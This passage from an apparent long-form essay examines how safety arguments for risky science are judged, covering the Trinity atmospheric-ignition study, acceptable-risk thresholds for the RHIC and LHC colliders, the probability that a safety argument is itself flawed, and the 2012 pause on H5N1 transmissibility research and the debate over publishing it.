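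Emil Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up a fuller calculation in 1946, a year after the first test, in a report that stayed classified until 1979. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain the calculation in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. Two nitrogen nuclei that fuse release up to 17.7 million electronvolts, which heats the nuclei around them. Some of that energy passes to electrons, which give off X-rays that escape because air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the X-rays remove it. Konopinski and his co-authors compared the two rates over a range of temperatures and called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". It fell as the air got hotter but stayed above 1.

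Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the 1946 report estimated it from the size of the nucleus and the electrical repulsion between nuclei. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure such reactions, and fusion turned out to be less likely than estimated, so the error was on the safe side. But the report also mentioned a "distant probability" that burning might spread in some more complicated way, and called further work highly desirable.

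Compton's limit comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing him. By her account, he had decided to stop if the chance of catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths (the probability multiplied by the number of people killed).

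The origin of the figure is unclear, because the 1946 report contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. Kent asked Bethe about it through an intermediary in 2000. Bethe thought Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". He had earlier blamed Buck, writing in the 1970s that she had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Horgan quotes that reply in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* and prints a 1991 interview in which Bethe said that Compton had never seen the calculations.

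Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, since he apparently never corrected a story that made him look willing to gamble with everybody's lives. If so, the estimate was worthless, but the limit still shows what a senior scientist thought tolerable in wartime. The limit caused no controversy among the magazine's readers.

### Kent's search for a threshold

Kent tried to work out a limit from risks that society already accepts or refuses. He began with Dar and colleagues' supernova bound of 2 in 100 million over RHIC's planned ten years. With 6 billion people alive, that allows up to 2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 expected deaths. The weakest of the Brookhaven panel's revised bounds, 1 in 100,000, allows up to 60,000. Kent accepted that the true risk was zero if current theory was right, but he argued that anyone who offers a bound as sufficient reassurance on its own should be willing to proceed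 even if the risk were that high.

Most people happily ignore a personal risk of 2 in 100 million, about an American's chance of being killed by a shark in a given year. Kent justified counting expected deaths with two premises: killing N people is at least N times as bad as killing one, and risking deaths is at least as bad as causing the expected number for certain. The second premise reflects the ordinary aversion to risk that leads people to buy insurance. Together they imply that a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing 120 people. Kent was confident that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill that many, whatever its scientific benefits, and guessed that most people would put the acceptable number of deaths below about ten.

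Álvaro De Rújula, a co-author of the supernova bound who also led CERN's panel, told *New Scientist* that multiplying the bound by the world's population was "absurd". To reject the result, he would need to reject one of its premises. He could say that people should ignore probabilities below a certain level, but he would then have to name that level, which is what Kent was asking for.

Kent's much stricter figure comes from British policy on radioactive waste. The reasoning goes like this:

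1. The UK's National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators of a disposal site to go on reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million a year. The limit applied to the people most exposed, typically between a few and a few hundred.
2. Kent assumed that a typical accident of this kind would kill about five of them. The policy therefore tolerates about 10⁻⁶ × 5 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year.
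3. If a disaster would kill 6 billion people, the same number of expected deaths corresponds to a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ (6 × 10⁹), or about 8 × 10⁻¹⁶. Kent rounded this to 10⁻¹⁵ a year and said that an acceptable risk should be well below it.

The supernova bound works out at 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, so it is 2 million times too weak to meet this standard.

The step from five people to 6 billion is open to question, because a limit on the risk to the most exposed people can be read as protecting each individual, however many others share the danger. On that reading, a one in a million yearly chance of destroying the Earth would just about comply, since nobody's risk would exceed the limit. The radiation rules alone therefore do not commit anyone to 10⁻¹⁵, though allowing the larger risk seems a terrible policy, for reasons that Kent's premises explain.

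Kent went further by counting future people. If 10 billion people live at any time, each for 100 years, and humanity lasts another billion years, extinction would prevent about 10¹⁷ lives. That is 10 million times the number who would die, so counting those lives lowers the limit to 10⁻²² a year. Kent noted that the radiation board gave future people at least as much protection as those alive now. However, the board was protecting people who will exist. Extinction would prevent future people from existing, and Kent conceded that it is difficult to say who bears that loss.

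Some policymakers at CERN and Brookhaven considered a more lenient standard, the "asteroid test", under which an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might wipe out humanity, so the natural risk is perhaps 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ a year. Kent objected that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by saying that far more people die naturally. He also noted that people may be able to deflect asteroids.

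The table puts these standards on the same footing, for a ten-year experiment and 6 billion people.

| Standard | Highest acceptable risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that limit | Does the supernova bound (2 × 10⁻⁸) meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compton's reported limit, applied to the whole experiment | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 18,000 | Yes |
| Asteroid test, at 10⁻⁹ a year | 10⁻⁸ | 60 | No, too weak by a factor of 2 |
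| At most one expected death | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 | No, by a factor of 120 |
| Consistency with radiation policy | 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.00006 | No, by a factor of 2 million |
| The same, counting future lives | 10⁻²¹ | 6 × 10⁻¹² | No, by a factor of 20 trillion |

The panel's weakest lunar bound fails every test in the table, including Compton's.

Another objection to such limits is that no risk is worth taking without a benefit, so Kent should have weighed the benefits too. He agreed in part, because physics might lead to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and even a small chance of that could outweigh a risk of 10⁻¹⁵. But Brookhaven would then have had to argue that the risk was worth taking, and it had argued instead that the risk was negligible.

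The other objection is that limits this strict would stop far more than colliders. Kent thought it was too early to say, because nobody had seriously tried to meet the limits. He suggested more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments before running RHIC in full. These might well have strengthened the bounds on the risk, but they probably could not have justified a figure like 10⁻¹⁵. To claim a risk that small, a physicist would have to be almost impossibly sure that the argument contained no mistake.

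### What a reported probability leaves out

Ord and colleagues turned this problem into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. X can happen in two ways that exclude each other, with the argument sound or with it flawed, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability of two things both happening is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Writing P(X|A) for the probability of X given A, this becomes

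P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Its authors can check their work and add backup arguments, but they cannot fully account for the chance that the whole report is wrong.

Suppose that a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, and a reader gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. She also thinks that a flaw would probably make no difference, and puts the chance of catastrophe in that case at 1 in 1,000. Then

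P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so it hardly matters how small the reported number is. Mangano once mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. He was referring to the chance that a particular white dwarf would have survived if dangerous black holes were possible. If a report gave 10⁻⁴⁰ as the chance of disaster, the reader in this example would still end up at one in a million. If a report gave 10%, on the other hand, she could ignore the correction.

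Error rates in other work suggest that 1 in 1,000 is too low a guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers, which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all of them received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the real error rate should be higher. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though a mistake can kill. Another study found that about 11% of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed, mostly because of rounding and copying errors. Johnson used figures like these to suggest a chance of error between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 for the LHC's safety case.

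These are rough substitutes, because a rounding error rarely overturns a conclusion and few biology papers get the scrutiny that CERN's safety case did. Still, a long argument can go wrong in many places. Ord and colleagues counted around 30 steps in the supernova argument. Even if each step has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 0.3%, far larger than the 2 in 100 million that the argument was meant to establish.

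They then applied the formula to the LHC, when the world's population was 6.5 billion. Suppose that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths.

1. The total probability of disaster must be below 1,000 ÷ (6.5 × 10⁹), or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.
2. The part that comes from a flawed argument, P(X|not A) × P(not A), must be below that too.
3. Grant, generously, that only one in 10,000 arguments of this quality has a serious error. Then P(X|not A) must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻⁴, or 0.15%.

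Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without a substantial argument. They concluded that CERN's report should not be treated as final, and that people from outside physics should help estimate the missing quantities. Kent's radiation standard would be far harder to meet. A ten-year experiment with the same 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw in its safety argument would need P(X|not A) to be below 1 in 10 billion.

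### Errors of theory, model and calculation

An argument can fail in several places. Ord and colleagues separate the theory, which is the general science behind it, from the model, which applies that science to the case, and from the calculation. The argument is sound only if the theory and the model are adequate and the calculation is correct. If calculation errors are independent of the others, then

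P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct).

For example, with probabilities of 99.9%, 99% and 99.9%, the argument has about a 1.2% chance of failing. Most of that chance comes from the model, so rechecking the arithmetic would barely reduce it.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was a failure of theory. He calculated from the planet's rate of heat loss that it was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundredth of the true figure. Nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat inside the Earth, so Kelvin could not have found the error by checking his work. Calculation errors are more mundane. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Calculation errors can also stay hidden until conditions become extreme. For nine years, a standard search routine in the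 Java programming language contained a bug that appeared only with very large lists.

Ord and colleagues' example of a failure of the model is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test on 1 March 1954. The fuel contained two isotopes, or forms, of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to contribute to the explosion and treated lithium-7 as inert. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, only 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, so they had left out most of it. They predicted a yield of five or six megatons and got 15. Fallout spread over parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The designers understood nuclear physics well enough, but their model of this explosion omitted a reaction that supplied much of the energy.

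Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, uses the Castle Bravo mistake to question the earlier study of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The same laboratory made that mistake after more years of work and with better knowledge of fusion. Ord argues that the chance of a major error in the ignition study should have been below 1%, and doubts that anyone could have been that confident.

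The comparison is useful but a little unfair, because the Castle Bravo designers were trying to predict the most likely yield, whereas Konopinski and his colleagues chose pessimistic assumptions. Those assumptions protected them against a wrong value in the model, such as how readily nitrogen fuses, but would not have protected them against leaving something out, which was the mistake with lithium-7. They did look for omissions, and considered reactions involving hydrogen from steam as well as those involving nitrogen, but nobody can be sure that such a list is complete.

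A scientist's hopes can also do the most harm in modelling, because someone has to choose what the model includes. Even calling an assumption "conservative" can hide a choice. Ord recounts that in 1939 Enrico Fermi thought it conservative to play down the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, while Leo Szilard thought it conservative to assume that one would happen and take precautions.

### Do the objections succeed?

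A common complaint is that the formula would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, and any argument that it won't might be flawed. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a way for a pencil to do this, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two risks cancel. Johnson makes a related point about a remark by the physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed, who told the *New York Times* that there was a minuscule probability that the LHC "might make dragons that might eat us up". The LHC's critics were relying on a specific mechanism, whose first step was predicted by published theories, rather than on the fact that anything is possible.

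That answers the objection about pencils, but the collider is less clear-cut. There is a known account of how it might cause a disaster and also, as Kent admitted, a small chance that its discoveries would one day prevent one. The formula covers only the danger, so a decision would also need an estimate of the benefit, which is at least as speculative as the estimate of the danger.

If the reported risk is one in a billion, allowing for error in the argument will almost always raise the estimate, because the true risk can be at most one in a billion lower but could be far higher. Another objection, that doubt about an argument could just as easily lower the risk as raise it, holds when the reported risk is moderate.

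Ord and colleagues accept that the formula also applies to their own paper, since they may have made a mistake, and they calculate the effect. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should believe the reported one in a billion, and a 10% chance that their corrected figure of one in a million is right, the combined estimate is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻⁷. That is still 100 times the reported figure. I find this reply convincing, as long as one in a million was a reasonable correction.

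How far the reported risk can be trusted depends on P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it is. Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If P(X|not A) is also 1 in 1,000, the reported risk of one in a billion rises to about one in a million. If it is one in a million, the risk rises to only about 2 in a billion.

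A flaw in a safety argument does not make the experiment dangerous. If Giddings and Mangano had made a mistake about white dwarfs, black holes would be no less likely to evaporate. Suppose A stands only for the white dwarf argument, and a physicist gives a 1 in 100 chance that the LHC can make black holes, a 1 in 1,000 chance that they fail to evaporate, and a 1 in 10 chance that such black holes would be dangerous to the Earth. P(X|not A) is then one in a million, well under the 0.15% limit. These numbers are invented, and each might be badly wrong, but they do not look absurd.

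This objection refutes any claim to have measured the LHC's risk, and it weakens the suggestion that the risk was unacceptable. But the main point still holds, which is that a reader cannot take an estimate of one in a billion at face value. The reviewers have to explain why the experiment would probably be safe even if their main argument failed, and they should include that explanation in the safety case.

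### How to make an argument less likely to fail

The best remedy is a second argument that does not depend on the first. Suppose two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and either one, if sound, limits the risk to one in a billion. If they are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If we keep the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 when both are flawed, the total risk is about 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 2 × 10⁻⁹. The second argument makes the estimate about 500 times smaller.

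Much of that benefit disappears if the two arguments share an assumption. In the table below, each argument still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, but some of that chance comes from the possibility that the shared assumption is wrong.

| Share of each argument's chance of failure that comes from the common assumption | Chance that both fail | Total risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
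| One tenth | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Half | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |

If two arguments share half their chance of failure, adding the second only halves the risk. In the case of RHIC, people had suggested informally that theory and the cosmic-ray bounds might be convincing together even if neither was enough alone. Kent warned that the bounds also relied on theoretical assumptions, so the same surprise in physics might undermine both.

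Safety arguments can also be combined so that each one covers some of the situations in which the previous one fails. Ord and colleagues praise CERN's argument about black holes for this.

Replication is best at catching mistakes in calculation. Suppose an argument has a 1 in 100 chance of a bad model and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrong calculation. A second team that catches nine out of ten calculation errors reduces the total chance of failure only from about 1.1% to 1.01%. If other physicists had repeated the Castle Bravo calculation and also left out lithium-7, they would have got the same wrong yield. Replication helps more when the second team builds its own model. Where smaller accidents of the same kind are common, reviewers can also compare a model's predictions with the record of those accidents, but no collider has had a minor black hole accident.

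Ord and colleagues also recommend using opposing teams, an idea they credit to the physicist Francesco Calogero. A blue team tries to assess the risk objectively, a red team tries to show that there is a danger, and the two criticise each other's work over several rounds. This counters the tendency to stop looking once people have the answer they want. For the wartime bomb, Ord suggests a red team that would also have argued that even a small remaining risk was too great. He would also have had a separate group of physicists analyse the problem from scratch, to see whether they found the same reasons for thinking it safe.

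Ord and colleagues say that methods like these could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. They offer no evidence for that figure, and the table suggests that reaching it would require teams with very little in common. A red team from the same field will have learned the same theory. It may be good at finding a missing step or an overconfident phrase, as Kent did at Brookhaven, but it could not have corrected Kelvin's error, because physicists did not yet know about radioactivity.

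Some gaps in a safety argument can only be closed by measurement. Wiescher and Langanke report that Alexander Zucker, who measured nitrogen fusion at Oak Ridge, was not told directly why anyone wanted the data. This was because of military secrecy, but it also gave him less reason to hope for a particular result.

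## What did the 2012 pause on H5N1 research and the WHO meeting settle?

Brookhaven and CERN finished their safety reviews before their colliders started. The main review of the H5N1 experiments began after two laboratories had made the altered viruses and written up their results, so officials could argue only about who should read the papers and what the laboratories should do next.

### Why the two studies caused alarm

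Ron Fouchier led one study at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. NIH funded both. Each group produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers often use as stand-ins for people.

Between 2003 and May 2012, WHO confirmed 604 human infections with H5N1, 357 of them fatal, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Making avian influenza aerosol-transmissible in mammals* (2012), a background paper for members of the Biological Weapons Convention. Most of those infected had caught the virus from animals. The 1918 influenza killed 50 to 100 million people, though that was only about 2% of those it infected. A strain nearly as lethal as H5N1 that spread easily between people could be much worse.

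Before these experiments, nobody knew whether H5N1 could spread easily among mammals. Once it was clear that the virus could, people worried that an altered version might escape by accident, or that somebody might use the published methods to make one deliberately.

Scientists disagreed about how great the danger was. The death rate of almost 60% counts only confirmed cases, which may leave out people with mild infections who never saw a doctor. Many researchers who looked for H5N1 antibodies in the general population found none, while others found them in as many as 5.6% of people. Assuming that doctors missed no deaths, a true death rate as low as 2% would require about 30 infections for every confirmed one. But even at one-twentieth of the official death rate, the virus would kill about 3% of the people it infected, a higher share than the 1918 flu killed.

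The results in ferrets also might not apply to people. Some influenza viruses spread between ferrets but not between people, and the experiments use few animals. Fouchier and Kawaoka had both taken part in earlier ferret research that made H1N1 influenza look more harmful than it turned out to be. Testing the viruses on people would be unethical, so some experts wanted to assume the worst. If ferrets are a poor guide to people, the viruses are less of a threat, but the experiments also reveal less about how a human pandemic might start.

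### The request to withhold details

The US government asked the NSABB to assess the two manuscripts. On 21 November 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the main finding without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The Department of Health and Human Services accepted this advice and passed it to the authors and journals on 20 December. The editors of *Nature* and *Science* agreed to comply if the government could find a way to give the full papers to scientists who needed them.

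In a statement reprinted by the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, the board's members called their recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences and the risk "of unusually high magnitude". They compared the moment to Asilomar. They had also discussed a moratorium on publishing such results, rather than on doing the experiments.

WHO also worried that keeping the results secret could weaken the virus-sharing system that was supposed to give early warning of a pandemic. In 2011 its member states had adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which countries share dangerous influenza viruses and receive some of the benefits of research on them. The two laboratories had obtained their viruses from Indonesia and Vietnam. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* explains that countries might be less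 willing to supply viruses if other governments then restricted the results.

### The researchers' pause

Thirty-nine influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on 20 January 2012, saying they wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and how they limited the risks. They referred to a "perceived fear" that the viruses might escape and assured the public that the experiments had been safe. Their letter did not mention delaying publication, as CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) pointed out. Fouchier said "it's a pity that it has come to this" and acknowledged that he and his colleagues worried that a government might stop the research.

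The pause resembled the one Berg's group called for in 1974, but the researchers gave up less, because Fouchier and Kawaoka already had their main results. They did suspend follow-up work, which ended up stopping for a year. Their letter treated the problem largely as a need to explain the research better.

Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute that had paid for both studies, said the researchers had been wary of an open-ended halt. Michael Osterholm, an NSABB member who directed an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, welcomed the pause but thought it "overambitious" to expect an international plan within 60 days. On the day of the announcement, 18 leading virologists wrote to the NSABB asking it to reconsider its advice.

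### Two days in Geneva

WHO limited its February meeting to people who had played some part in the research, supplied the viruses, or might help carry out a solution. Besides Fouchier, Kawaoka, Fauci and the journal editors, the 22 participants included Paul Keim, the NSABB's acting chair, and health officials from Indonesia, Vietnam and China. CIDRAP News' *Flu News Scan* (2012) also lists a South African specialist in ethics and law and the heads of influenza laboratories that work with WHO. According to Butler's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, most of the participants were influenza researchers.

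The participants at the WHO meeting first went over how the viruses had reached the two laboratories and who had reviewed and overseen the research. Fouchier and Kawaoka then presented their work, and the participants read both the redacted and full versions of the papers.

The proposed compromise was to publish redacted papers and share the missing details with approved scientists. Somebody would have to decide who qualified, send the details securely to laboratories in many countries, and prevent leaks. The participants concluded that no one could set up such a system quickly, given the differences between national laws. They also thought that redaction would achieve little, because the methods were already in wide use and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a critic of the research, agreed that there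 was little to gain, since many influenza researchers had already seen the papers.

These are good reasons to doubt that redaction would have stopped an expert, but they are less persuasive about people with fewer skills, who might have needed the full instructions. The participants accepted that other research might need a system for restricted sharing in future, but did not think it could work for these two papers.

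The participants at the WHO meeting saw no point in destroying the viruses, which might be useful for later research. The viruses would stay where they were, in laboratories with enhanced biosafety level 3 containment, just below the highest level. They asked for the pause to continue until the "relevant authorities" had determined the conditions for further work, while other H5N1 research went ahead. Didier Houssin, a French official who took part, said a safety review would have to consider whether to limit such experiments to the few dozen laboratories in the world at the highest level, BSL-4.

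Keiji Fukuda, a WHO assistant director-general, said afterwards that the group had reached consensus on every major point except full publication. CIDRAP News reported that Fauci and Keim did not support full publication and still stood by the NSABB's advice. Fukuda said everyone agreed that nobody could quickly create a system for restricted sharing, but Keim later said he was disappointed that the group had not agreed to publish redacted versions soon.

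Fukuda also said the research made it clear that H5N1 could spread more easily "between people", as quoted in UN News' *Experts decide to delay publication of flu virus research after UN-organized talks* (2012). That went beyond the evidence. The meeting's report concluded more cautiously that the viruses could become more transmissible among mammals and that the studies gave no estimate of how likely this was to happen in nature.

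### What the meeting left undecided

The participants set no date for ending the pause or for publication, though Fukuda hoped that everything would take "a matter of months". They also did not name the authorities who would set the conditions for new experiments, or say what should happen if those authorities disagreed.

David Fidler, a professor of international law at Indiana University, thought the WHO meeting had left the dispute where it began. He wrote soon afterwards, in *The WHO Meeting on Controversial H5N1 Research*, that research and publication were still on hold because influenza scientists and the US government still disagreed. The participants had ruled out redaction, the compromise many people expected, but had not said who would take part in the next stage, how they would reach a decision or what criteria they would use. Fidler also thought it inconsistent to delay sharing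 the results for an unspecified time if public health needs were urgent enough to rule out redaction.

Fidler was right that the meeting had not settled the disagreement about publication. But Fouchier and Kawaoka had presented unpublished data and clarified their findings at the meeting, and it later became clear that this had given the US government a reason to ask the NSABB to look at the papers again.

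Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, objected to how the group was reaching its decision. He thought the heavy involvement of scientists and WHO's interest in protecting its virus-sharing agreement would tend to make the group oppose restrictions. He feared that officials would now try to educate people out of their concerns, an approach risk communicators call "decide, announce, defend". The meeting's report gave him some grounds for this fear, because one of its two conditions for publication was a communications plan to explain why the studies were important and why they should be published. The other was a review of safety and security.

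His main point, that society should decide how safe is safe enough, is a good one. Virologists can estimate how often viruses escape from laboratories and how much the research might improve surveillance, but that expertise does not qualify them to decide how large a chance of a pandemic other people should accept in return. The participants did not name an acceptable level of risk, so outsiders could not see what judgement they had made. It would be unfair to expect 22 people to settle that question for the world in two days, and Fukuda said that later meetings would discuss the broader issues with more people. The value of that answer depended on whether WHO held those meetings before the experiments resumed.

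### Why the NSABB changed its mind

On 29 February Fauci said the government had asked the NSABB to review the new data from Geneva, according to CIDRAP News' *Details of H5N1 study spark queries from congressman, experts*. At the same event, Fouchier said his virus was not highly lethal to ferrets that caught it through the air, though many people had assumed it was. Kawaoka had already written in January that his virus did not kill ferrets.

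The board met on 29 and 30 March. It read revised manuscripts, questioned the authors, and received a classified security briefing and unpublished data on H5N1 in nature. It voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

The majority concluded that the papers would not immediately help anyone do harm, because neither seemed to describe a virus that both spread through the air and caused severe disease. They also thought the findings might improve surveillance, and worried that withholding them would damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could be misused in the near term, because his virus appeared to them as harmful as the strain it came from. They also doubted that mutations found in a laboratory would closely match those that arise in nature.

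The board also described its test differently. In its first review, it had weighed the harms of full publication against the benefits and found the harms greater. In March it said it supported unrestricted publication unless somebody could directly misuse the information to create a significant near-term risk, or the risk was too great for any benefit to justify. This test makes it harder to justify withholding a paper. The board may have had the same presumption all along, but the new evidence alone may not explain the reversal. The Congressional Research Service notes that the board never explained how much weight it gave to each factor.

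Osterholm, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that NIH had arranged the meeting to produce the result. In a letter described in CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), he wrote that experts who advised on how easily others could repeat the work were doing similar research. The board had heard from nobody doing front-line surveillance, although better surveillance was a main argument for publication. He called the security briefing one of the most useless he had ever heard. He thought the board had "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript" by endorsing these papers without settling the policy.

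Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for science policy, rejected the charge of bias, saying that Osterholm had misunderstood some of the facts and had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance (CIDRAP News, *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*, 2012). Her reply answers the suggestion of a hidden plan better than the complaint about expertise. NIH had paid for the studies and was organising their review, so it had a particular reason to look for advisers from outside the field.

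The board was reasonable to reconsider when the authors corrected an important misunderstanding about lethality. But outsiders could not check the whole case for the reversal, because some of the evidence was unpublished and some was secret.

The government accepted the board's advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government granted an export licence. *Nature*'s editors had commissioned their own assessment of the risks and benefits, which favoured publication. They also announced that they would not consider redacting key details from any future paper.

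### What WHO did next

The participants in Geneva had asked for more than a delay. The table compares their requests with what had happened by the time the researchers ended the pause.

| Request in February 2012 | Position on 23 January 2013 |
|---|---|
| A qualified group to define safety and security standards | WHO had consulted experts informally and issued one page of guidance |
| More public awareness of the research | WHO had launched a communications plan in March 2012 |
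| A further discussion of the scientific and social issues | WHO had scheduled a meeting for 26–28 February 2013 |
| A pause until the authorities had set conditions for new work | Some countries had set them; the United States and Japan had not |

WHO's *Guidance for adoption of appropriate risk control measures to conduct safe research* (July 2012) has six short points. Under it, national authorities should approve and oversee the laboratories working with the altered viruses, and those laboratories should meet recognised standards for managing biological risks. But it requires only "the appropriate biosafety level" without naming one, and leaves final responsibility to individual countries and laboratories. It also advises any laboratory that cannot identify and control the risks to refrain from the work. That is sensible, but a laboratory that fails to identify a risk may not know that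 the advice applies to it.

The wider consultation was supposed to answer critics such as Sandman. In May 2012 WHO was planning to include security specialists, governments and the public as well as scientists. The consultation aimed to identify the main concerns about dual-use research, find gaps in how countries managed it, and discuss new ways to fill them (WHO, 2012). The meeting came a month after the researchers had declared the pause over, so it could not influence that decision. In 2025 WHO was still discussing how journals should handle such papers (WHO, *Governance of dual-use research*).

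Other bodies held meetings during the pause, including the Royal Society in London and the US National Academies. In July 2012 a network of influenza centres funded by Fauci's institute was preparing to hold a meeting, closed to journalists, on how to lift the pause. Adolfo García-Sastre, one of the meeting's organisers, said that opening it would attract "too many people". He also doubted that it would end the pause, because the decision was not really up to influenza researchers, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies* (2012).

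### How the pause ended

Three months later García-Sastre joined Fouchier and Kawaoka in calling for an end to the pause. In *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* (2012), they argued that some countries had now settled their safety conditions and that it was unreasonable to wait for all the others. They wrote that the broader questions about dual-use research were not specific to H5N1 and would take a long time to resolve.

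The countries that had decided did not agree on what containment was safe. A Dutch government advisory commission thought Fouchier's enhanced BSL-3 containment was still adequate. Canada required BSL-4 for H5N1 viruses that could spread efficiently between people. WHO had left each country to choose its own conditions for future work, although the participants in Geneva had spoken of "the conditions" as if there would be one set.

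Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues ended the pause in January 2013. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* (2013), they wrote that the pause's aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". They said that researchers needed suitable facilities and approval from their government and institution to restart, and should wait in countries that had not yet decided.

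The researchers thought the Netherlands and China were among the countries that were ready. Fouchier expected to restart, within weeks, the part of his work that did not depend on NIH money, while Kawaoka had to wait. Collins and Fauci (2013) said in *Statement of Drs. Collins and Fauci concerning intention to lift moratorium* that a US framework for funding decisions should be ready in several weeks.

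Ebright told CIDRAP News that ending the pause was "premature and irresponsible". He said that nobody had independently assessed the risks and benefits, and that people who did or funded the research had dominated the discussions. *Nature* supported part of this complaint in an editorial on the day the pause ended, saying that a formal, quantitative risk assessment, like those common in the nuclear industry, would have improved the debate. The editorial also credited the pause with closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits and better explanations of the precautions.

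### Would the research help to prepare for a pandemic?

The researchers first argued that H5N1 was already a natural threat. The virus was circulating in birds and continuing to evolve, and the experiments suggested that relatively few genetic changes could let it spread among mammals. Officials who knew which changes mattered could look for them in samples from infected birds and people, choose better strains for vaccines, and decide how large a stockpile to keep. Fouchier and his co-authors conceded that basic research might bring no immediate applications, but argued that knowledge built up over time would leave the world better prepared.

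Critics agreed that better surveillance would be valuable but doubted that these results would provide it. Tom Inglesby (2012), who directed a biosecurity research centre, told a US Senate committee that practical improvements were "highly unlikely" in the near future. Specialists at the UN Food and Agriculture Organization and elsewhere had told Osterholm that the data would not fundamentally change surveillance in affected countries without major new resources. A health worker cannot act on a warning mutation if nobody collects the sample or analyses it in time. Surveillance focused on the laboratory mutations could also miss different ones that had the same effect. In response, Kawaoka proposed monitoring viruses for dangerous traits rather than relying on a fixed list of mutations.

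The most solid benefit was the discovery that H5N1 could spread between mammals, because some governments might otherwise have dismissed the threat. But the NSABB's original proposal would have let the journals announce that discovery without the details. The discovery is therefore a stronger reason for doing the first experiments than for publishing them in full or continuing the work. Osterholm himself thought the research should continue and trusted Fouchier and Kawaoka to do it safely. He was more worried about less careful laboratories that might copy them.

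In the letter ending the pause, the researchers argued that the benefits outweighed the risks because a similar virus might emerge in nature. That conclusion does not follow without some idea of the quantities involved. Let q be the yearly chance of a natural H5N1 pandemic, r the fraction of its harm that the research would prevent, and e the yearly chance that the research causes a pandemic of similar size, whether by accident or misuse. The research reduces the expected harm only if

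q × r > e.

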